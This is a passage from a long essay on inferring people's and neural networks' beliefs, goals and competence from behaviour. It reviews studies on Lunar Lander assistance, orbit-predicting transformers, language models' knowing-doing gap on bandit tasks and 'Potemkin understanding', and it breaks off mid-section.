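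Moving the start two cells further back would distinguish the two explanations. If Lena wants the original goal, now six cells away, and thinks each press moves two cells, she will press three times. If she understands the button and wants the nearer cell, now four cells away, she will press four times.

A researcher who is wrong about someone's beliefs can also be wrong about that person's preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that researchers who leave out beliefs can mistake the effects of those beliefs for preferences. If a driver avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed, a researcher who assumes she knows it is open will conclude that she dislikes the bridge, and will wrongly predict that she'll keep avoiding it after she learns the truth. Researchers run the same risk when they infer values from a language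 model's moves through a maze.

### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, made this kind of inference work for much more complicated controls. People first perform tasks whose goals the researchers know, and a computer searches for the laws of motion under which the people's actions would make the most sense. The researchers can then use those laws to infer a person's unknown goal.

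The first stage requires observing a user pursue several goals, because her actions toward a single goal would fit a model in which every button takes her straight to it. Reddy and colleagues checked this on a 49-cell grid with simulated users who had mixed up what the arrow keys did. The more goals these users pursued, the more accurately the method recovered their mistaken ideas. It also recovered the assumption of another simulated user, who behaved as if inertia didn't exist and kept swinging past the target. In a further test, a standard method got the users' goals wrong when it assumed they knew what the keys did, but got them right when it was given the users' own ideas about the keys.

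Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with the ordinary controls and 45 with help from the computer, and the order varied between people.

The candidate models were 100 random settings of the game's physics, including its speed and the power of the engine. Speed mattered most. The players' actions fitted a slower game better than the real one, as if they thought they had more time and gravity was weaker.

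The computer used this result to help players. When a player pressed a key, the computer calculated where the spacecraft would go next in the slower game, then took whichever action would bring it closest to that position in the real one. This didn't require information about where the player wanted to land. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

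The players' ratings also show that a self-report can be a poor guide to the model a person acts on. Without help, they gave "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" an average of 4.58, slightly above the neutral point, but gave "I didn't crash" only 1.17. With help, their rating of their own understanding rose to 6.00, although the computer had changed the game to suit their assumptions rather than teaching them any physics.

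Slow reactions could also explain why the slower game fitted so well. A player who knows exactly how fast the spacecraft falls, but fires the engine a moment late, will look like someone who thinks it falls more slowly. Each person's play led to the same model, which a shared mistake about the game or a shared limit on reaction time would explain equally well. Reddy and colleagues allow that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version, because the real one is too hard to calculate with. To check, one could show the players a falling spacecraft, hide it, and ask where it will be a second later. Players who are merely slow to react would answer correctly.

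The success of the help doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The experiment compared the help only with no help, and the help reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have made landing easier whatever the players believed. But its success is good evidence that the slower game predicts something useful about how they play.

### Rational but not optimal

Reddy and colleagues gave people goals and then inferred what they assumed about the controls. Neuroscientists often can't do this with animals, because they don't know how much an animal minds walking to its food. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) proposed inferring an animal's assumptions and preferences together. They assume that the animal does what best satisfies its preferences, given a possibly mistaken idea of the world. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) describe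 such behaviour as "rational but not optimal" in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, which extends the method to continuous movements such as steering.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated animal with two feeding boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random in each box, and the box's colour was an unreliable hint of whether it held food. In the first box, food appeared with a probability of 0.15 at each moment, but the animal assumed 0.2. It also assumed that food disappeared twice as fast as it did. The animal incurred a penalty of 0.3 of a food reward for opening a box and 0.4 for walking from one box to the other. The researchers recovered both its wrong assumptions and these penalties from its movements and the colours it saw.

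A real animal that returned to a box early might expect the food to reappear soon, or might not mind the walk. The method can tell these explanations apart only because it uses decisions from many situations and assumes that the animal understands how the task works and is wrong only about the numbers. The simulated animal met that assumption by design. Kwon and colleagues also tested their method on simulated agents, so that they could compare its answer with the truth. Such tests show that the method works if its assumptions hold, but a real animal may be confused in ways that no setting of the numbers can describe.

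In most experiments on animals and people, the goal has been clear. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) studied monkeys using a device that turned their brain activity into movement. The mismatch between how the device worked and how the monkeys seemed to expect it to work explained about 65 per cent of their movement errors.

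*Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* (Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022) studied people steering with a joystick in virtual reality. A target appeared on the ground for one second, and they had to drive to where it had been. On some trials, the joystick set their speed almost directly, as in a car on a dry road. On others, it mainly set their acceleration, so they sped up and slowed down gradually, as on ice. Nobody told them which kind of control they had or how close they had come to the target.

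People tended to travel further when the controls were sluggish than when they were responsive, even when the targets were equally far away. Someone who always assumed the controls were somewhere in between would make these errors, because a sluggish joystick, like a spacecraft's, would carry her further than she expected. Stavropoulos and colleagues found that a bias in people's estimates of the controls explained the results well. People could see or feel themselves moving throughout, but this feedback wasn't enough to correct the mistake.

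### Any goal fits any behaviour

The researchers in all these studies limited the explanations they would consider. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what would happen without such limits. They were concerned about AI systems that might learn what people want by watching them, even though people often act against their own goals.

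"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a goal R together with a *planner* p, which turns any goal into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's false beliefs, biases and lapses. A planner and a goal fit the person if p(R) is what she actually does. The paper's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner fits, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the goal is.

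This allows some very odd explanations of Lena's presses. She may want nothing and press by reflex, she may want to make exactly the presses she makes, or she may hate making exactly those presses and always do what she hates most. Starting her two cells further back rules out none of these, because each can be extended to cover whatever she does there. In fact, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

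Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a researcher can't rule out these silly explanations by preferring simple ones, because the silly ones are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the reflex explanation contains almost nothing else. A sensible account of human goals and biases needs a longer program. Another program of about the same length gives the person the opposite goals and a planner that works against them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results only semi-formal because a program's length depends on the programming language, but changing to another reasonable language would probably not make the sensible account the simplest.

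This seems right as an argument about behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann think observers need some assumption about the person's goals or planning that they can't derive from watching her. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must already share such assumptions.

A researcher can supply the missing assumption by giving people a goal, and this seems to help a great deal. When Reddy and colleagues simulated users who had mixed up their keys, a method that inferred goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from known goals. Some activities already have an obvious goal. In tennis, an example Rawat and Rust use, a researcher can assume that the server wants to win and infer his beliefs from how he serves. People can still pursue goals of their own, though, and some of the *Lunar Lander* players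 may have enjoyed crashing.

A researcher can also ask her what she is trying to do. The catchers described earlier couldn't say how they judged a ball's flight, but any of them could have said that they were trying to catch it. Accepting such an answer means assuming that it's honest, which is often safer than guessing her goal.

*Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* describes a task that a player can complete with either of two strategies. Monkeys can't say which one they are using, so the researchers first told people which strategy to use and checked that they could identify it from the people's movements. They then looked for the same signs in monkeys. This method assumes that monkeys using a strategy move much as people do, and the researchers did find corresponding behaviour in the two species.

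Observing people in varied situations helps once an assumption of this kind has narrowed the possible explanations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when a person plans well and has no false beliefs, some differences in what she values don't show in her choices, however many a researcher records. Roughly, someone who enjoys entering the kitchen and regrets leaving it just as much will take the same routes through the house as someone who feels nothing about kitchens. Rawat and Rust report that observing people in two sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but it wouldn't resolve the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

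A researcher may also not need to choose one explanation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an AI agent might do in a new situation under any of the world models that fit its past behaviour. If they all lead to the same safe action, an assessor doesn't need to know which one the agent uses, but if one leads to an accident, the assessor knows to test for that one next.

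### A score and a pattern of errors

Most judgements of competence use much less information than this. An examiner typically looks at whether someone succeeded and how hard the task was. Suppose strong candidates correctly answer 60 per cent of hard questions and 95 per cent of easy ones, weak candidates correctly answer 10 and 80 per cent, and half of all candidates are strong. By Bayes' rule, a candidate who gets a hard question right has an 86 per cent chance of being strong, compared with 54 per cent for one who gets an easy question right.

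Mercier, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Who knows what?*, found that people judge each other in much this way. They reanalysed an experiment in which 848 people learned that somebody had correctly answered one quiz question, such as how old the Sun is, then predicted whether that person could answer 14 others on the same topic. The participants' average predictions were close to the truth. A Bayesian model in which success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, plus some luck, explained 90 per cent of the variation in those average predictions. It fitted better than two simpler rules, one of which treats any success as proof that the person's ability at least matches the question's difficulty.

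A follow-up by Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues, *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, found much the same for mental arithmetic. The researchers told observers only whether the person had been right or wrong, not what answer she had given, partly because using her wrong answers would require a model of how people make mistakes in arithmetic.

Wrong answers also reveal a person's assumptions. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. She will wrongly answer 45 to 52 − 17 and 55 to 81 − 36. A classmate with the same marks understands subtraction but makes scattered slips. A teacher who saw only their scores would expect the same result from both on the next test. But the teacher can use the first pupil's errors to predict that she will get 78 − 25 right and answer 53 to 75 − 28, and to decide what to explain to her. Anna Rafferty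 and colleagues had already used this sort of inference in educational games to identify students' mistaken beliefs and give them suitable hints.

Explaining a mistake in a physical skill may not be enough to correct it, since the people steering with a joystick kept making their mistake even though they could sense their own movement. An employer might do better to change the controls, as Reddy and colleagues did for their players.

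A score is usually enough to predict how someone will do on more tasks of the same kind. Lena missed the goal twice, so she will probably miss it again. But if a new version of the software moves the marker two cells with each press, she will reach the goal immediately, while a colleague with a perfect record on the old version will overshoot.

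## A network that predicts orbits: accurate forecasts without Newton's law

Like Lena's colleague, a neural network can build up an excellent record, and it often can't be questioned about how it did so. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that predicts where planets will go. The network outputs only positions, so there is no self-report to compare with its behaviour. The question is whether its success shows that it has the right model, in this case Newton's law of gravitation.

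The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers. It trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Its task was to predict the next entry in a list of positions recorded every week or every six months. On new systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing the planet stays where it is, and a hundred steps ahead it was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

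*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) uses a circular orbit to show that even perfect predictions may not reveal the underlying law. Suppose an object circles a centre at distance 1 and speed 1, in suitable units. A pull that weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does, will keep it on that circle. So will a pull that grows in proportion to the distance, like a spring's, if it is equally strong at distance 1. No recording of the circle can show which pull is at work. But an object released from rest at distance 2 would initially accelerate inwards at 1/4 under the first law and at 2 under the second.

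Most of the simulated planets moved on ellipses with the star off-centre. A spring-like pull would not produce such orbits, so the training data rule out that law, but they don't rule out a method that uses no force at all. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and could predict orbits very accurately without knowing why they had that shape. Isaac Newton's law, which implies the same ellipses, came decades later.

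### The inductive bias probe

A network's *inductive bias* is its tendency to fill in missing cases in one way rather than another after learning from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned how a system works would fill in the missing cases in a way that fits that system, and they used this idea to build a test called the *inductive bias probe*.

The probe is easiest to follow in the simplest world they tried, which Vafa describes in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) as a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on the first of, say, five pads and calls out each move as left, right or stay. A network learns to predict the next call. The legal moves depend only on which pad the frog has reached. "Right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end on the second pad, so the same moves are legal after either.

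1. The researchers give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and collect 100 sequences of calls, each with the label of the pad where it ends.
2. They train a copy of the network a little further, to predict the label from the sequence.
3. They record which labels this copy predicts for other sequences.
4. They repeat this with new labels and a new copy, 100 times in all.
5. They check whether sequences that end on the same pad get the same label from each copy, and whether sequences that end on different pads tend to get different ones.

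The researchers scored each check on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. With five pads, the transformer's first choice of next move was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same pad alike and 0.68 for telling different pads apart. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same checks. Scores were higher with fewer pads.

The orbit version replaces the pad with the planet's relative position and velocity and the two masses, and the labels are weighted sums of these quantities. The researchers compared the network with a simple system that received the true quantities directly. If the network extrapolated from the same quantities, it should give similar answers for any two situations where the simple system does. Often it didn't, and it also gave similar answers for very different situations.

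### The force on a planet

Under Newton's law, the force between a star and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Doubling the distance quadruples r², so the force falls to a quarter.

Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on the forces in our own solar system, giving it 1 per cent of the true values. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. They did this for five random samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. The first was

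F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂)

Suppose the star's mass is 1 and the planet moves from distance 1 to distance 2. The part in square brackets goes from 2.44 to 2.30 and the other part from 0.50 to 0.67, so their product goes from 1.22 to 1.53. The force rises by about 25%, whereas under Newton's law it would fall by 75%. Three of the other formulas leave out distance.

Vafa and colleagues describe the network as behaving as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same network after the same further training. A simpler explanation is that its predictions don't follow any short formula, so the search found a different poor summary of them each time.

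To check that the test could be passed, the researchers gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its answers in all five samples, although the system contains no law and estimates each force from the two most similar cases it has seen. Passing the test therefore depends more on having the right quantities than on having the law, and the network had to work out those quantities from positions.

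Simpler training data didn't help much. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, and the search returned m₁/exp(r). This force at least weakens with distance, but doubling the distance from 1 to 2 cuts it to 37 per cent of its previous value, and doubling it again cuts it to 14 per cent.

### Othello and three new tasks

The researchers also trained five types of network on the moves of 20 million Othello games, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. The transformer's first choice of next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. On the inductive bias probe, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training had not improved either score.

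The trained transformer was worse at telling apart boards that allowed the same next moves (0.46) than boards that didn't (0.63). This makes sense because it was trained only to predict moves, and two boards with the same legal moves are nearly interchangeable for that purpose.

They are not interchangeable if the new task is to say which player has more discs. Yet the trained transformer learned this task to 96 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for one that started from scratch. It also did better on two other tasks that depend on where the discs lie. Evidently, something useful can carry over even when a model scores poorly on the probe.

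Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks. However, they give the correlations without plus or minus signs, and the scores in their tables give negative correlations with accuracy of −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three tasks. One untrained network with an extreme score strongly influences these figures, so they don't show that networks with better probe scores tend to do worse. But to find out how a network will do on a new task, it is better to test it on that task than to rely on its probe score.

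### Three changes to the design

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original network missed Newton's law because of how it was set up, and they changed three things about that setup.

The first was how positions enter the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary code, so at the start of training the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues could recover only a rough map of space from the trained network's codes, and a circular orbit appeared on it as blurred clouds. A network without a good map will have difficulty computing distances, and therefore forces. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead.

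Vafa and colleagues had found that ordinary coordinates worked worse, probably because when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, small errors build up until the predicted planet flies off or falls into the sun. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with such errors. Ordinary coordinates then gave better predictions than the codes.

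The third change was to limit how much of the past the network could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. A network that receives only the last two positions can easily work out the straight-line part. It still has to learn the acceleration, which is the force per unit of the planet's mass.

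Liu and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the networks had learned. A *probe* in this more common sense is a simple classifier or formula trained to read information from a network's internal activity, whereas the inductive bias probe uses only a network's outputs. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in each quantity the linear probes could recover.

| Past positions available to the network | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
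|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

A network given two positions encodes the force almost exactly, as Newton's method requires, while one given a hundred encodes the dimensions of the ellipse, as Kepler's requires. The network given a hundred positions also predicts better, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

This explains the original finding more than it overturns it. Vafa told MIT that his team was asking whether such systems had so far moved from prediction to deeper models, not whether they could. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can be made to represent force, but their own network with the longer record again favoured something other than Newton's law. They also used an easier setting, in which the star's pull at a given distance never varied. Finding the force inside a network doesn't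 show that the network could use it on a new task, and Liu and colleagues only speculate that it would help in situations far from the training data.

### Damage from the further training

A network might also fail the force test because the further training changed it. To check this, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026). They first left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its internal activity. In 50 sets of test systems outside the range of the original training, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The same kind of probe applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the network's processing of those positions. But when the researchers retrained the whole network to predict force, as Vafa and colleagues had done,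 the correlation was 0.05.

Internò and colleagues found that this retraining had weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance. They blame training data in which every star had the same mass. That explanation could apply to the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It fits less well with the test that produced the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues report using stars of varied mass in that test.

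The result makes it hard to treat the failed test as proof that the original network contained nothing like force, but it is weaker evidence that the network contained Newton's law. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the readings was 0.1/r² plus an extra sine term, while the simplest was 1/(1/r + 1.16), in which force grows with distance. For Venus, the correlation fell to about 0.4. A network may also carry information about force without using it to predict positions.

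Further training can also make a network look better than it was. In the same study, networks that were bad at predicting a simulated supernova contained almost no readable information about its energy. Full retraining raised the correlation with the true energy from 0.21 to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task during the test.

The result of Vafa and colleagues' force test therefore depends on both the network and how it is adapted. An engineer who plans to retrain the whole network for a new task should take the failure seriously, but there is reason to expect better results from keeping the network unchanged and training a small readout, at least for planets like those in the 50 test sets.

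### Kepler as a forecaster

The network could still be competent without Newton's law, because its job is to predict orbits and it does so very well. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, goes further and counts this kind of success as a degree of understanding, if the predictions come from an internal model of real regularities rather than memorised examples. He calls the understanding of such networks "fractured" because it often consists of pieces that work locally and rarely fit together into a few general principles.

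Kepler's description of the planets supports this view. He was a good forecaster of Mars even though he didn't know about gravity, and Newton's law would have improved his forecasts only slightly. Liu and colleagues' results even suggest that a forecaster with imperfect measurements may do better with ellipses than with Newton's law. Where both methods work, requiring the right law would mean rejecting a good forecaster for no practical gain.

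Kepler's example also shows where such competence can end. He found from the planets that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. Applied unchanged to a star four times as massive as the sun, this rule gives a year of twelve months for a planet at the Earth's distance. Newton's law gives six, because the star's mass affects how fast the planet moves. Someone who has watched the planet for a while can predict its path by extending the ellipse, but predicting its year before anyone has observed it requires the law, or at least some experience with other stars.

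The training of Vafa and colleagues' network included stars between half and five times the mass of the sun, so its range is wider than that of Kepler's rule, but still limited. The simulations left out the pull of the planets on each other, which is small when the planets are light. If one planet were nearly as heavy as the star, the others would no longer follow fixed ellipses, and we can't tell from the network's record how well it would predict their orbits.

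Forecasting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round its orbit would be another informative test. Anyone using Newton's law could forecast the new path from the spacecraft's position and velocity just after the engine stops. A method that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions would give wrong forecasts for a while, because most of those positions would belong to the old orbit. An almanac publisher could rely on the network for planets like those it was tested on, but a mission planner would first need to see it forecast flights like this one accurately.

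## Language models that state the right rule and do not apply it

Unlike the orbit network, a language model can answer questions about the rule that applies to a problem, often correctly. An examiner can then check whether it follows its own answer. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a very simple problem, choosing among buttons that give different rewards.

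### A rule for choosing buttons

In a *bandit* task, named after the "one-armed bandit" (a slot machine), a player repeatedly picks one of several options. Each option pays a random amount around an average unknown to her. If she always picks the one that has paid best so far, she may never discover a better one, but trying the others can cost her money.

The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, gives every option a score and picks the highest. The score is the option's average payoff so far plus a bonus, which is larger for options the player has rarely tried. In one common version,

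score = average + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the trial, n is how often the player has tried that option, and ln is the natural logarithm. At trial 20, 2 ln t is about 5.99. Suppose option A has averaged 0.6 over 16 tries and option B has averaged 0.4 over 4 tries.

| Option | Tries | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0.6 | √(5.99/16) = 0.61 | 1.21 |
| B | 4 | 0.4 | √(5.99/4) = 1.22 | 1.62 |

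The rule picks B, although A has had the higher average so far, because four tries are weak evidence of B's true average. If B kept averaging 0.4, its bonus would shrink with each try, and the rule would pick B six times before going back to A.

If there is also an option C that the player has never tried, its n is zero and its bonus is infinite, so the rule picks C. Schmied and colleagues would call C the *optimal* choice and B the *greedy* one, meaning the option with the highest score among those the player has tried. They would count A as "other", although "greedy" more often means picking the highest average. Once the player has tried every option, the highest-scoring tried option is also the optimal one, so no choice is greedy in their sense.

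### Gemma 2's scores and its choices

The test used the largest version of Google's open language model Gemma 2, which has 27 billion parameters. The researchers told it to write down the UCB rule, calculate a score for every button and choose accordingly. It played 64 bandits of 50 trials each, making 3,200 decisions.

To measure "knowing", the researchers recalculated the scores and checked whether Gemma 2 had given the highest one to the right button. They ignored errors in the figures because Gemma 2 struggled with square roots and logarithms. To measure "doing", they sorted its choices into optimal, greedy and other. Its calculations were right 87 per cent of the time. When they were right, it made the greedy choice 58 per cent of the time and the optimal one only 21 per cent. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89 per cent for correct calculations and 64 per cent for greedy choices.) The name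 for this mismatch, the *knowing-doing gap*, comes from earlier studies of language models playing games.

A choice can be greedy only while some button remains untried, so Gemma 2 passed over a button it had never pressed in at least 58 per cent of the trials where its calculations were right. This also makes the 87 per cent less impressive, because finding the top score takes no arithmetic while a button is untried. Gemma 2 only has to notice that it hasn't pressed the button and write "infinity".

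In one response printed in the paper, Gemma 2 had pressed a blue button four times and a green one seven times. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and all the other buttons infinity, adding that it would explore those later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and chose green. The choice followed from that conclusion, but the conclusion contradicted the scores it had just listed. Gemma 2 also wrote that the formula favours green because more observations make green's average more reliable, when the bonus actually favours buttons with fewer observations. It got the formula right, but the response doesn't show that it understood the rule.

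Several faults could produce such a choice. Gemma 2 may fail to treat infinity as larger than 1.47, which a researcher could check by giving untried buttons a score of 1,000 instead. Or it may favour buttons that have given high rewards, regardless of the rule it has just written out. Other results in the paper support the second explanation. Without any instruction to use UCB, Gemma 2 tried only about 65 per cent of ten buttons in 50 trials. But when the researchers ensured that every button was tried at the start, its later choices were nearly as good as those of the UCB rule, so it could use information about all the buttons once it had it.

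This reluctance doesn't look like a fixed belief that unknown buttons are bad. When ten options had numbers instead of colours, Gemma 2 tried almost 90 per cent of them.

Sticking with a good button can also be sensible for a player who wants to win as much as possible in 50 trials. With 20 buttons, Gemma 2 lost less reward than the UCB rule, which the researchers attribute to the short game. In the knowing-doing test, however, the instructions were to follow the rule, so the greedy choices there were mistakes even if a preference for immediate reward might explain them.

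### Training on rewards and on examples

*Reinforcement learning* makes a network more likely to repeat choices that brought higher rewards. Schmied and colleagues used it to train two smaller versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the models' own written reasoning. Both then lost less reward. Training raised the share of ten buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried from about 40 per cent to about 52 per cent. Giving it an extra point of reward during training for each new button raised the share to 70 per cent.

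The smallest version also tended to repeat whichever option appeared most often in its record, even if that option gave low rewards. When the record contained up to ten repetitions, training reduced how often it did this from 70 to 35 per cent of choices. With many more repetitions, the tendency remained strong.

The researchers conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. But they ran the UCB test on the largest version before any such training, and they don't report repeating it on any trained version. Their results show that training made the smaller versions explore more, but not whether it also made those versions' choices fit their calculations better.

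The smallest version learned by imitating 32,000 recorded games in which the choices followed the UCB rule, and then played about as well as the rule. It did so even when the records left out the calculations behind the choices. Like the catchers, a language model can evidently learn to act as a rule requires without stating the rule.

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with only three options and got a very different result for "knowing". They compared an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a version they had trained to draft a plan before acting. The ordinary model identified the best option from its calculations in just 13.7 per cent of trials, and the trained one in 16.5 per cent. In those trials, the ordinary model went on to make the right choice 41.6 per cent of the time, and the trained one 50.3 per cent.

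Both "knowing" rates are below the 33 per cent expected from naming an option at random. Perhaps many responses contained no usable answer, or the scoring was stricter than in the Gemma 2 test. Having three options also leaves few trials in which writing "infinity" is enough, but this could only explain a drop towards chance. The improvement from training is also hard to interpret, because the two language models were tested on different trials, about 440 for one and about 530 for the other. Together, the two groups' results don't support a general claim that language models know the UCB rule and merely fail to use it.

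### Why a definition is good evidence about people

Teachers often treat a correct definition as a sign that a student understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether this inference is justified depends on the ways people get concepts wrong.

Suppose people understand the word "haiku" in only three ways. Some correctly think it is a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and some think any three lines will do. The table shows how each group would answer three questions, along with the answers of a language model that fits none of these descriptions.

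| | Gives the pattern as 5-7-5 | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Rejects a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who understands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person who thinks it is 5-8-5 | No | No | No |
| Person who thinks any three lines will do | No | Yes | No |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | No |

Among these people, anyone who gives the right pattern will also judge poems correctly, so an examiner can stop after the first question. Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest set of questions with this property a *keystone*. The second question alone isn't a keystone, because the person who accepts any three lines also answers it correctly.

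In the paper's notation, f* is the correct way of sorting cases into examples and non-examples, and F_h is the set of all the ways people sort them. A set of questions S is a keystone if any way of sorting in F_h that agrees with f* on S must agree with f* everywhere. This guarantee does not cover a language model whose way of sorting lies outside F_h. Such a model has *Potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets other cases wrong. The term comes from the fake villages that had impressive fronts with nothing behind them.

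A good exam score would still predict good scores on similar exams, but it might not predict how well a model does on other tasks that human candidates with the same score can do.

The argument is sound, but its premise doesn't fit real people very well. Argyris's officers and Ryle's chess player could state good principles without acting on them. Pupils also memorise definitions, and Mancoridis and colleagues accept that we might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until she has applied it a few times. So a correct definition is imperfect evidence of competence in people too. It may be even weaker evidence in language models, which have processed many definitions in training and could reproduce one much as Zerner borrowed his basketball ranking.

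### Thirty-two concepts

Researchers tested seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to see how often they define a concept correctly but fail to use it. The tests covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

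The language models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they did three kinds of task. In classification, they decided whether something was an example of the concept. In generation, they wrote an example that also met extra conditions. In editing, they changed a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The table gives the failure rates the paper reports and the share of answers that were actually wrong.

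| Task | Reported failure rate | Answers wrong | Range across the seven language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% | 23.5% to 33% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 29% to 52% |

The first two columns of figures differ for classification because the researchers doubled the error rate there. Classification is a yes-or-no task, so guessing gets half the answers right. If a language model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it will get (1 − k)/2 wrong, and doubling this gives 1 − k, the share it doesn't know. This is reasonable if the models were guessing, but they may have had wrong ideas about some examples instead. The paper also describes the failure rate as the percentage of wrong answers, so a reader could think the models misclassified more than half of the examples, when they classified nearly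 three-quarters correctly.

Some tasks were also hard for reasons other than the concept being tested. One game-theory task was to invent a game with three moves for each player and an exact number of *Pareto-optimal* outcomes, meaning outcomes in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Some versions also required every payoff to be different. A student who fully understands Pareto optimality might still need several attempts.

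DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that the difficulty of the tasks contributed to its failures. In game theory, it misclassified only about 9 per cent of examples but failed 63 per cent of the generation tasks on the same concepts. If it had misunderstood the concepts, it should have had more trouble recognising examples. Mancoridis and colleagues answer this objection by presenting failures that nobody who understood the concept would make. Each one is persuasive, but together they can't show how many of the failures were of this kind. Researchers could find out by giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly.

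The psychological examples raise a different problem, because the right answer to many of them was a matter of opinion. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each writer showed a particular bias. In one post, a man worries that his girlfriend is secretive about her phone. The psychologists had to decide whether this showed "naive cynicism", the mistaken assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Two readers who know the definition could easily disagree. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the majority vote on 41 per cent of such questions, but some of this may reflect disagreement about the writers rather than the concepts.

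The researchers also tested whether adding a few practical questions would make a better keystone than a definition alone. They required the language model to get some classifications right as well, then checked whether it could answer ten further questions, and found only modest improvement. But answering all ten correctly is a demanding standard. A language model that is right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, would meet it only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35).

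### Wrong but consistent, or inconsistent

A language model that misuses a concept may have a consistent wrong idea of it or no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine language models produce examples and non-examples of each concept. In a separate session, they showed each one its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept.

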